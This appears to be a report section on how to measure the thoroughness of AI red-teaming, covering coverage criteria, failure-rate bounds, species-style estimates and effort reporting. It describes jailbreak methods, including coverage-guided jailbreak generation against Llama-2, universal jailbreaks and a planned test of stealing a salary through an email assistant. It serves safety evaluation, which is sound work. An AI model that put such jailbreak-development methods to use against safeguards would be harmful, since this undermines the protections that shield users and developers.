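Researchers questioned neuron coverage early on. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* pointed out that 25 random inputs can bring it close to 100 percent while errors remain unfound. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues asked in a paper's title whether neuron coverage is a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks. Ren and colleagues list this paper among six critical studies from 2019 to 2024, some of which found too little correlation between coverage and model quality. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) also mentions scepticism about whether test generation should aim to raise neuron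 coverage. Most of this early work concerned networks that classify images.

### Jailbreaks and neuron coverage

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, tried the criteria on four open language models with between 125 million and 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They first had to drop several of the criteria. K-multisection coverage, for example, requires the range of every neuron's output over all the training data. Storing the internal activity for 8,000 queries, about 0.0002 percent of the training data, took 5.2 terabytes.

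They measured how much coverage rose when they added 500 queries of another type to 1,500 ordinary ones. The table shows the average rise in plain neuron coverage across the four models, relative to the starting value. The figures are for the attention layers, where a model combines information from different parts of the text.

| 500 queries added | Rise in neuron coverage |
|---|---|
| Paraphrases of the ordinary queries | 3.2% |
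| Malicious requests in plain wording | 6.2% |
| Jailbreaks built from malicious requests | 15.2% |

Jailbreaks clearly produce different internal activity from paraphrases, but they raised neuron coverage by only 3 percent in the models' other main type of layer. NLC was even harder to interpret because its starting values ranged from about 2,400 in the smallest model to 333 billion in the largest.

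The experiment also didn't test 500 new ordinary queries on different subjects, so it can't separate the effect of an attack from the effect of unfamiliar text. Jailbreaks often wrap a request in long, strange instructions. The biggest rise, 24 percent, was in Pythia-12B, which has had no safety training and so has no safeguards for a jailbreak to get past. Unusual wording is a more likely explanation for that rise, a possibility Zhou and colleagues also mention.

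They also used coverage to guide attacks on Llama-2. Starting from five jailbreaks, GPT-4 wrote ten new versions of each in every round, and the version that raised coverage most became the starting point for the next round. By the fifth round, they had 32 successful jailbreaks, compared with 12 when they picked the next starting point at random. This was a small trial on one model, but it suggests that coverage may help a red team choose which attack to develop next.

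Zhou and colleagues then trained a small classifier to recognise jailbreaks from the number of active neurons in each part of the model. Its average accuracy was 93.6 percent. That is good evidence that internal activity carries information about attacks, but a tester cannot use the classifier to work out how many kinds of attack are still missing from the tests.

### Errors compared with noise

Ren and colleagues included the kind of control that Zhou and colleagues had lacked. In October 2026 they reported tests of seven criteria on language models with up to 7 billion parameters. For the classification tasks, such as sorting news stories by subject, they began with 5,000 inputs that the model had classified correctly and made two altered copies of each. Both copies had similar small changes to the text, but only one of the changes made the model's answer wrong. In one question, for example,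 changing "How" to "Htow" did not affect the answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" did.

If coverage detects errors, harmful changes should raise it far more than harmless ones, but Ren and colleagues found an average difference of only 0.32 percent across the criteria. One criterion counts the neurons whose activation goes above its highest value in the training data. In models that generate text one word at a time, harmless changes raised this measure by 21.8 percentage points and harmful ones by 22.6. Nearly all the extra coverage came from adding new text, whether or not it caused a mistake.

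Coverage was better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared varied inputs with sets made by slightly altering a small number of texts. Coverage ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 combinations of model, criterion and setting, and identified sets with a better balance of categories in 30 of 33. A red team could use coverage to check whether a set of 5,000 prompts consists mostly of variations on a few hundred. The team could also compare the texts themselves, as the embedding methods for red-team prompts do, without access to the model's internals. Ren and colleagues did not test whether neuron coverage works better than comparing the texts.

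Finally, they generated 10,000 altered inputs with and without guidance from coverage:

| Guidance | Inputs that caused an error |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Plain neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Activations outside the training range | 1,815 |
| Activations above the training range | 1,801 |
| All three criteria | 2,045 |

The three criteria together raised the share of errors by 4.56 percentage points, from 15.89 to 20.45 percent, or 29 percent more errors. The paper's introduction gives the improvement as 3.35 percent, which matches none of its tables. Plain neuron coverage added only 15 errors.

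These errors are misspellings and word changes that fool a classifier, so the results don't transfer directly to jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues leave attacks such as prompt injection to future work. Still, their experiment is evidence against treating a rise in neuron coverage as a sign that tests are getting closer to a model's failures.

### From neurons to safety concepts

Most neurons in a language model deal with things that have nothing to do with safety, such as grammar or geography. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, therefore measure coverage only along directions in the model's internal activity that they associate with harmful requests. RACC stands for "representation-aware coverage criteria", and an earlier version of the paper used the name RACA. The method works as follows:

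1. The tester chooses 100 harmful prompts, balanced across the categories of harm in a benchmark. This is the calibration set.
2. The model reads each prompt, and the tester records the activity in four of its middle layers. In each layer, the record for one prompt is a list of thousands of numbers.
3. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, finds the direction in which the 100 lists differ most. It then finds the direction at right angles to the first that accounts for most of the remaining difference, and so on. The tester keeps 64 directions and calls them safety concepts.
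4. For each new test prompt, the tester calculates how far the model's activity lies along each direction.
5. Six criteria turn these values into coverage scores, which the tester averages over the four layers.

The calculation in step 4 is

f<sub>j</sub>(x) = v<sub>j</sub> · (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the model's activity on prompt x, μ is the average activity on the calibration prompts, and v<sub>j</sub> is the direction for concept j. A large value means that the prompt activates the concept strongly.

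The simplest criterion is safety feature coverage (SFC), the share of concepts that at least one test activates above a threshold ε. For a test set T and n concepts,

SFC = |{j : f<sub>j</sub>(x) > ε for at least one x in T}| ÷ n

In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, a request for a tutorial on manipulating stock prices activates 14 of the 64 concepts, so that prompt alone gives an SFC of 22 percent.

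Pairwise concept coverage (PCC) carries the idea of pairwise testing inside the model. It counts the pairs of concepts that a single prompt activates together:

PCC = |{(i, j), i < j : f<sub>i</sub>(x) > ε and f<sub>j</sub>(x) > ε for at least one x in T}| ÷ (n(n − 1) ÷ 2)

Sixty-four concepts form 2,016 pairs. A prompt that activates 24 concepts covers 276 of those pairs, or about 14 percent. Under PCC, the nose and red neurons would not count as covered together until someone tested the clown.

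The other four criteria are:

- Top-k feature coverage, the share of concepts that are among the k strongest for at least one prompt. Wei and colleagues set k to 2.
- Feature intensity coverage, which divides the strength of each concept into ten bands and counts the bands that the tests reach.
- Semantic cluster coverage, which sorts the calibration prompts into 32 groups and counts the groups that have at least one test prompt nearest to them.
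- Cluster boundary coverage, which counts the groups with a test prompt that is nearest to them but still unusually far from their centre.

### What adding prompts did to the scores

Wei and colleagues wanted a measure that rises when testers add effective jailbreaks but stays much the same when they add paraphrases or harmless prompts. They started with harmful prompts from the SorryBench benchmark and added different types of prompt. The table gives the average change relative to the starting value for three models with about 7 billion parameters each.

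| Prompts added | Six RACC criteria | Five neuron-level criteria |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.82% | +8.75% |
| Paraphrases | +1.74% | +7.77% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.76% | +21.56% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.67% | +9.60% |

When Wei and colleagues started with a set of harmful prompts, adding the harmless prompts raised the neuron-level average more than twice as much as adding the jailbreaks did. This helps explain the earlier result from Zhou and colleagues, who started with ordinary queries and found that jailbreaks raised coverage. In both studies, the neuron-level criteria responded to text unlike what was already in the set.

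Almost all of the 21.56 percent increase came from the other four criteria. Plain neuron coverage was already about 0.99 for the starting prompts and rose by only 0.56 percent. A tester relying on it would have concluded that the work was nearly finished before adding any jailbreaks.

RACC was also better at sorting a mixed pool of prompts. Half of the pool was paraphrases and harmless prompts, and the task was to pick out the useful half. On SorryBench, 70 percent of the prompts selected using RACC's combined score were useful. With the neuron-level score, 25 percent were useful, worse than the 50 percent expected from random selection.

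These results support RACC as a filter for irrelevant prompts. The evidence that jailbreaks in particular raise its coverage scores is less consistent. Wei and colleagues also tested the effect of their settings on one model, Vicuna-7B. At the default settings, adding successful jailbreaks raised coverage less than adding additional harmful prompts in 10 of 12 comparisons, across six criteria and two benchmarks. In the accompanying text, Wei and colleagues report the opposite for the first three criteria. In the main experiment, jailbreaks still raised coverage more on average, but by less than two percentage points on SorryBench.

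### How much a high score is worth

RACC scores depend on the threshold, as neuron coverage scores do. In tests on Vicuna-7B, SFC for the same set of prompts fell from 0.72 to 0.20 as the threshold rose from 3 to 8. Wei and colleagues offer a way to set the thresholds from the calibration prompts, which stops testers from choosing a value that inflates the score, but it doesn't establish which value is enough for safety.

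The list of concepts comes entirely from harms that somebody already knew about. When Wei and colleagues calibrated RACC on two categories of harm at a time, test sets from two other categories scored about 25 percent lower than sets of equal size from the same two. They present this as a strength, because it shows that RACC measures the chosen harms and not just anything unusual. But a tester who selects prompts by their score would tend to discard prompts about a harm that is missing from the calibration set, and those may be the prompts the team most needs.

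A high PCC score doesn't require a harmful prompt. In a case study, the prompt that added most to PCC asked the model to explain how it protects user data from hackers. The benchmark classes this request as harmful, but a worried customer might well ask the same thing.

The scores also don't depend on the model's answer. RACC records how the model represents a request, so a prompt can cover a concept whether the model refuses or complies. As with structural coverage, the tester still needs a grader and a separate count of failures.

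RACC requires access to the model's internal activity, which outside testers of a commercial model seldom have, though the developer could calculate the scores for them. The largest model in the experiments had 13 billion parameters, and Wei and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the method works on much larger ones.

Nobody has shown that a high coverage score means few failures remain, which is the main gap for a safety claim. Researchers could test this with several prompt sets of the same size but different RACC scores, using each set to find and fix failures in a separate copy of the model. An independent red team would then spend the same amount of time attacking each copy. If coverage measures thoroughness, the copies tested with high-scoring sets should be harder to break. Zhou et al., Ren et al. and Wei et al. did not run an experiment like this. They showed that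 coverage changes with the type of prompt and can help to find failures. These findings are useful for running a red-team exercise but provide little evidence about what the exercise missed.

### Whether interpretability can supply the list

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activity inside a model represents. If they could produce a complete list of the concepts and mechanisms a model uses, testers would have something much closer to the branches of a program. Testers could see, for example, that no test had activated the part of the model that deals with nerve agents, and they would know what sort of test to write.

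Wei and colleagues made a small start on this by looking at which prompts scored highest on five of the first ten directions in Vicuna-7B. They found recognisable themes: deception, workplace harassment, sexual content, weapons and self-harm. The top prompts on the deception direction came from two different benchmark categories, so a list taken from the model can differ from one that people wrote.

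That leaves 59 directions without names. Some may have no clear meaning, because 100 prompts can yield at most 99 directions, and the later ones describe small differences that may come from only a few prompts. The researchers also chose the number 64. Other interpretability methods, such as sparse autoencoders, can split a model's activity into thousands or millions of features, but the researcher still chooses how many. No method yet gives a complete list of a large language model's features.

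Even with a complete list of concepts, researchers would still have to test combinations of them. Sixty-four concepts form 41,664 groups of three, and a jailbreak may depend on an unusual combination of familiar ideas. Researchers would also have to show that a concept affects what the model does. A direction may be active when people ask about weapons without influencing whether the model refuses. One way to check is to strengthen or weaken activity along that direction and see whether the answers change.

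As of late 2026, a team can use the available lists to find further tests to run, but not to decide when to stop testing. Suppose a developer has 50,000 unlabeled red-team conversations, and almost none of them activates the direction labeled "self-harm". Someone can quickly read a sample. If the testers did skip the subject, they can write the missing tests. If the sample is full of conversations about self-harm, the direction does not mean what its label suggests, and the developer should stop counting it.

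## Estimating what testing has missed

Coverage measures can show that nobody has tried something, but not how often a model will fail in use. Testers can estimate the failure rate from the test results, using statistical methods that don't require a list of attack types or neurons. The main condition is that the tests are a random sample of the inputs the safety claim covers, which red-team tests seldom are.

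### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to an unknown share p of requests. A tester draws n requests at random from real use, and all n answers are safe. If the requests are independent of each other, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A higher failure rate makes a clean run less likely, so the tester can work out the rate at which its chance is only 5 percent:

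(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After n tests with no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the rate above which such a run would happen less than 5 percent of the time. The probability that the true rate is below this bound is not necessarily 95 percent, because it also depends on how likely a low rate was before the tests.

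After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is 0.03 percent. If the chatbot receives 100 million similar requests a day, it could give anywhere from zero to 30,000 harmful answers a day. Lowering the bound to one harmful answer a day would take 300 million clean tests.

If one of the n tests fails, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ n. Teams usually fix the fault and may want to restart the count from zero. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that keeping the failure in the count and assuming the fix changed nothing is more cautious. In one example, a claim that needs 4,602 tests without a failure needs 9,229 in total after one failure.

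The formula also depends on how the team ran the tests:

- The tests must be independent. If a team makes 10,000 prompts by rewording 100 originals, the results may be worth little more than 100 tests, which would give a bound of 3 percent.
- The grader must recognise failures. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to 0.06 percent.
- The tests must all use the version that the claim is about, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out for self-driving vehicles.

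A very long run of tests without a failure can even lower confidence that a system is safe. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers an assessor who is 75 percent confident that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and who wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, every test without a failure adds confidence. If the assessor has some doubt about independence, a cautious estimate of confidence rises at first but later falls, because a long run without failures makes it more plausible that the tests are too easy or that the grader is missing failures.

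### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures of critical aircraft systems to happen less than once in a billion hours. To show this with 95 percent confidence by testing alone, engineers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Complex flight systems are so expensive that a test programme can rarely afford more than ten copies.

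Engineers might instead fix each fault they find, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line. Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to calculate how many faults engineers would have to remove before the line reached the required rate. Just finding the last of those faults would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Testers therefore remove these early, leaving faults that rarely cause failures. In the paper's data from a command and control system, total testing time increased almost twelvefold while the average time between failures increased less than fourfold.

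They also calculated what a clean run implies for someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, the probability of another t clean hours is

t<sub>0</sub> ÷ (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50 percent chance of another 1,000 hours without one, but only a 9 percent chance of another 10,000.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at this work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and noted that cheaper computers had made far more testing possible, so doubts about the test equipment and the grader mattered more. They also objected to readers attributing a fixed limit to them, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, because what engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence.

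This applies to chatbots too. A developer may be able to run 10 million prompts in a few days, which would reduce the bound to three in 10 million. But if the grader doesn't recognise a certain kind of harmful answer, running more prompts will not reveal it.

### What prior evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. With Bayesian inference, they express that knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. When testing finds few or no failures, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the prior. An engineer who chooses a prior for mathematical convenience may add assumptions that no evidence supports.

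In conservative Bayesian inference, an engineer states only the part of the prior that the evidence justifies, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million. The calculation then uses the least favourable prior that fits that statement.

Suppose this engineer wants to claim that a chatbot fails on at most one request in 10,000. In the least favourable case, the failure rate is one in a million if the claim is true and only just above one in 10,000 if it is false. The odds in favour of the claim start at 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires 19 to 1. The tests therefore have to roughly double the odds, which takes about 7,500 tests without a failure.

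If the engineer starts with only 10 percent confidence, the odds are 1 to 9, and the tests have to multiply those odds by 171. That takes about 52,000 clean tests, compared with 30,000 for the zero-failure bound, which uses no prior.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) made the same comparison for self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. Showing that a car is at least as safe as a human driver takes 275 million miles without a fatal accident if engineers use no prior. It takes 69 million if they start out 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human, and 476 million if they start out 10 percent confident.

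High confidence before testing needs good evidence. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from separate safety systems simple enough to verify by ordinary methods. Similarly, the guard that checks outgoing email could justify high confidence that Anna's assistant never writes to an unapproved address. Such confidence is much harder to justify for a language model by itself.

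A developer might cite its earlier models as evidence that a new one will meet the goal. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this argument. If all n earlier products met the goal, someone who began with no opinion should expect the next to meet it with probability (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). With five earlier models, that probability is 86 percent. But the developer would first have to show that all five met the goal and that the new model is similar enough to them.

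The prior evidence also limits what further testing can add. Zhao and colleagues show that if that evidence concerns a rate of one in a million, no number of clean tests will support a claim of one in ten million.

Caution about the prior can greatly increase the number of tests needed. Salako and Muhammad's example with 4,602 tests used a prior in which every failure rate was equally likely. They then kept only that prior's probabilities for three ranges of failure rate and assumed the worst within each range. The same claim, about 99 percent confidence that the next 46 uses would succeed, then required 46,861 tests without a failure. With some partial priors, a single failure makes the claim impossible to support, however many successful tests follow.

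Missing detail in the records can have the opposite effect. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examined a car's safety monitor, which can fail by stepping in needlessly or by not stepping in when needed. They found that failing to distinguish these two failures in the records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use the records cautiously. A red team should likewise record whether each failure was a leaked salary or a refused legitimate request.

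### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

A low failure rate doesn't show whether the team has found every kind of failure. Böhme addressed this problem for fuzzing, which tests software by automatically sending it large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it breaks. *STADS* (2018), short for "Software Testing and Analysis as Discovery of Species", treats kinds of program behaviour like species and uses statistics that ecologists developed for counting species.

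The main tool is the Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War:

Chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (attempts so far)

Suppose a red team has made 2,000 attempts and has seen 12 kinds of failure exactly once. The estimated chance that the next attempt will produce a new kind of failure is 12 ÷ 2,000, or 0.6 percent. This works because, if one attempt is removed at random, the other 1,999 will include the same kind of result unless the removed attempt was one of the 12.

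The estimate can help the team decide whether to continue. At 0.6 percent, a new kind should appear after about 170 more attempts on average. If each attempt takes ten minutes, that is 28 hours of work.

Testers can also use the method when they have found no failures. They sort the harmless responses into kinds and count the kinds they have seen only once. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the estimated chance of seeing a new kind of response is also an upper limit on the chance of seeing a failure, because a failure would be a new kind.

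The estimate can be a long way off when the sample is small. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any distribution of independent samples. With N samples, the error is at most

1 ÷ N + 2.42 × √(ln(4 ÷ γ) ÷ N)

with probability at least 1 − γ. For 2,000 attempts and 95 percent confidence, this gives 11 percentage points. The error will usually be much smaller, but the team can guarantee only that the chance of a new kind is below about 12 percent. It would need roughly 700,000 attempts to guarantee an error of no more than 0.6 points.

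The result also depends on what the team counts as a kind of failure. If the 12 single failures turn out to be variations on three weaknesses, each seen more than once, the estimate falls to zero. A team should therefore decide how to sort failures before it sees the results.

The estimate can also mislead a team that recalculates it every evening and stops testing once it looks low, because it may be low that evening by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers an upper bound that remains valid whenever the testers stop. In the paper's experiments, the bound also held when one session contained several kinds of failure, and when a program decided whether a failure was new by comparing its description with earlier ones.

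A single test of a condition may not be very reassuring either. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good–Turing to conditions that appeared fewer than a chosen number of times. A developer could use it to estimate what share of real use falls into conditions with fewer than, say, 50 tests.

### Comparing what two teams found

Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Testers can do something similar with two red teams.

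Suppose team A finds 30 weaknesses and team B finds 24, with 12 in common. Team B found 12 of team A's 30 weaknesses, or 40 percent. If it also found 40 percent of all weaknesses, its 24 are 40 percent of 60. The calculation is

30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60

Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different weaknesses, so the estimate is that 18 remain unfound.

The method assumes that the teams worked separately on the same version, that they can tell when two reports describe the same weakness, and that each weakness was equally easy to find. It also assumes that finding a weakness doesn't make team A more or less likely than chance to share it with team B. If the teams think alike, they find too many of the same weaknesses and the estimate is too low. If they divide up the work, they find too few in common and it is too high:

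| Weaknesses in common | Estimated total | Estimated unfound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 180 | 130 |
| 12 | 60 | 18 |
| 20 | 36 | 2 |

Two red teams that have read the same papers and use the same attack tools could easily produce the results in the last row because they tried the same things. A reader might wrongly conclude that the model is nearly free of weaknesses.

The estimate can be too low even if the teams work independently. Suppose a model has 100 weaknesses, and each team has a 60 percent chance of finding each of the 40 easy ones and a 10 percent chance of finding each of the 60 hard ones. On average, each team finds 30 weaknesses, 15 of which the other team also finds, so together they find 45. The formula gives a total of 60, which implies that 15 are left to find, but there are actually 55.

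Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in software that separate teams write to the same specification. Even if the teams work independently, their programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Evidence also suggests that some security weaknesses are easier to find than others. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, found that people rediscovered some types of vulnerability significantly more often than others, and more severe vulnerabilities more often than less severe ones.

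*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes the two-team method for computer code and warns that the estimate may have little value if developers are changing the code quickly. It also mentions another approach, in which developers plant weaknesses and count how many the testers find. If a team finds 15 of 20 planted weaknesses, it may have found about 75 percent of the real ones, provided the real ones are no harder to find.

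Estimating a total may not make sense. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, finds no reason to think the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities is limited in practice. Spring recommends fixing problems quickly and building systems that can withstand them, instead of trying to find the last one. Language models accept far more varied inputs than most programs, so the argument is at least as strong for them.

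Capture–recapture is therefore more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If two similar teams find few weaknesses in common, many probably remain undiscovered. If they find mostly the same ones, people with different skills should also test the system before anyone draws a conclusion.

### Measuring rare answers directly

Testers of language models have an advantage over people counting fish because they can send the same prompt many times, or read the probability of a particular answer from the model. This helps because a prompt that produced a refusal may still have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer.

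A tester using ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands of answers to that prompt to measure such a small probability. Importance sampling needs far fewer, because the tester samples from a source where harmful answers are common and then corrects for how much more common they are there.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives harmful answers by sampling from an unsafe version of it. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 20 percent of the time, and each harmful answer is 2,000 times less likely from the real model. About 100 of 500 samples from the unsafe version are harmful. The tester counts each as 1/2,000 of a harmful answer, for a total of 0.05, and divides by 500 to get an estimated probability of one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the real model would have a 95 percent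 chance of containing no harmful answers. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough for their method to estimate probabilities of about this size.

The estimate is for one prompt at a time. The tester still has to find out which prompts people send and how often.

Earlier work estimated probabilities across many inputs, but on a much smaller scale. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied models with no more than four layers on eight artificial types of text. They estimated how often a model's first choice for the next word, or part of a word, would be a particular rare one. They calculated the true probabilities from 4.3 billion samples, and these were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

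Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, but it works only if the search finds inputs that produce the rare word. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried fitting a statistical distribution to the model's internal numbers and extending it to rarer events. This method was less accurate but still better than ordinary sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work for the same range of probabilities, with a new method that also uses the model's internal activity.

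### Forecasting from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict what would happen with many more prompts than a tester can try. Their method works as follows:

1. The tester generates a set of prompts, such as 1,000 attempts to get instructions for making a dangerous chemical.
2. For each prompt, the tester measures the probability p that the model gives the harmful answer.
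3. The tester converts each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest.
4. The tester plots these scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, fits a straight line and extends it to the number of prompts expected in use.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave. For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one-in-10,000 (10<sup>−4</sup>) chance of working, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-1,000 (10<sup>−3</sup>) chance. The exponent has shrunk to three-quarters of its size, and the method assumes it will do so again with every tenfold increase in prompts. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 should then work 0.6 percent of the time, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 2 percent.

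Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They compared it with a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts instead of just the riskiest. The table converts their average errors into factors, so 10 means forecasts were typically ten times too high or too low.

| What they forecast | Error using the riskiest prompts | Error using all prompts |
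|---|---|---|
| Success probability of the riskiest prompt | 50 | 250 |
| Share of prompts that work with more than a chosen probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test prompts | 20 | 300 |

Forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time. They were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method. These errors are large, but developers can still use a forecast as a warning of a problem that has not yet appeared in testing.

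Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, but a model can word the same dangerous instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The average error for the riskiest prompt was only a factor of about 1.5.

The third row of the table shows how small risks add up. If 500,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99 percent. A tester who sent 1,000 such prompts once each would probably see no harmful answers.

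Jones and colleagues extended their forecasts to at most about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. They expect the method to work for billions of prompts but did not check this. They also assumed the prompts in use would come from the same source as the test prompts, and that attackers would not adapt to the model's responses.

The estimated probability of a behavior depends heavily on the choice of prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would use extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates varied substantially between models, and between sets of prompts for the same model. An estimate therefore means very little without a description of the prompts used.

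### When attackers choose the inputs

All of these methods estimate what will happen if future inputs resemble the test inputs. Attackers look for inputs that do not.

Suppose the chatbot with 10,000 clean tests fails on one ordinary request in a million. The tests had a 99 percent chance of finding nothing, and with 100 million requests a day there are about 100 harmful answers. Then someone finds a prompt that always produces a harmful answer and posts it on a forum, and 50,000 people try it the next day. There are now more than 50,000 harmful answers a day, although the bound allowed for at most 30,000. The bound fails because the requests are no longer like the ones in the test, even though the model has not changed and the calculation was correct.

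One reason Wu and Hilton give for studying rare outputs is that inputs that are very rare in training can become much more common when someone chooses them on purpose. More random testing doesn't solve this problem, because a tester could send a billion ordinary requests without ever producing the prompt an attacker would write.

Good red-teamers build on attacks that almost worked, so their attempts are not independent or randomly sampled. If 2,000 such attacks all fail, the team cannot apply the rule of three (3 divided by 2,000) and report that the model's failure rate is at most 0.15 percent. It can report what it tried and, separately, how much effort it put in.

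Some statistical claims still hold:

| Claim | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| At most 0.03 percent of ordinary requests get a harmful answer. | Yes, after 10,000 clean tests drawn at random from ordinary use, until that use changes |
| At most 0.3 percent of attacks from this program succeed. | Yes, after 1,000 clean tests drawn at random from the program's attacks, if the program doesn't adapt to the model |
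| This particular prompt works at most 0.1 percent of the time. | Yes, after 3,000 clean repeats with the same settings, whoever sends it |
| At most 0.1 percent of all possible attacks succeed. | No, because nobody can draw a random sample of all possible attacks |
| A determined attacker has at most a 0.1 percent chance of success. | No, because the attacker can keep changing the prompt until one works |

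All the claims that hold also assume that the grader recognises failures and that the model behaves in use as it did in the tests. The third claim holds against attackers because the only randomness is in the model's choice of words. But an attacker can send the same prompt many times. If each try has a 0.1 percent chance of working, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 1,000 tries will work.

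The second claim can be useful to a company whose chatbot is already in service. Suppose its logs contain 40,000 attempted attacks from last month. Staff can draw 1,000 at random, run them on a new version and grade the answers. If none of the attacks succeeds, the company can say that at most 0.3 percent of last month's attacks would succeed against the new version. It should repeat the test with next month's attacks, because people whose old prompts no longer work will write new ones.

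## Reporting the effort attackers needed

Random sampling cannot show how often a safeguard would fail against a determined attacker, so AI developers and outside testers now often report how much time, money or skill it took to break the safeguard, or how much of these testers used without breaking it.

Safe ratings also report how much effort attackers needed. A safe with the American TL-30 rating has withstood 30 minutes of attack by testers with common hand and power tools. A buyer can compare that time with how long a guard would take to arrive, even though the rating doesn't list which parts of the door the testers drilled.

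Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their networks, agree on the targets, the starting access and the number of days, then report how far they got. Cryptographers can often go further and calculate how much computation an attack would take. A computer that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 5 billion billion years, on average, to find a 128-bit key. That figure holds until someone discovers a faster method than trying every key.

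Nobody can do this calculation for a language model's safeguards. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) contrast the difficulty of breaking cryptography with a defence that a cluster of ordinary AI chips can break in 24 hours. An effort figure for an AI safeguard describes the attacks people tried, and a better attack may need far less effort.

### Specifying the test

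Suppose a company wants to know how hard it is to steal Anna's salary through her email assistant. It could commission this test:

> Three testers each have two years' experience of attacking AI systems and 40 hours for the test. They know how the assistant works and may use any software, but cannot see the model's internal activity. A method counts as a break if it gets the salary to an outside address in at least eight of ten new mailboxes. Testing ends at the first break or when the hours run out.

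The result depends on all of these terms. If a single leak counts as a break, the testers may finish in an hour. If they stop at the first break, the company learns how long one method took to find, but not how many others exist. A tester who sees at once whether an attack worked also learns faster than a thief who has to guess.

Many tests of AI safeguards look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most or all of a set of forbidden requests. Developers worry about universal jailbreaks because making a weapon involves many steps, and someone without expertise would need reliable help with most of them.

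### Anthropic's two trials

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that check the main model's inputs and outputs and block what looks harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each at least half as detailed as the answer a model without safeguards would give.

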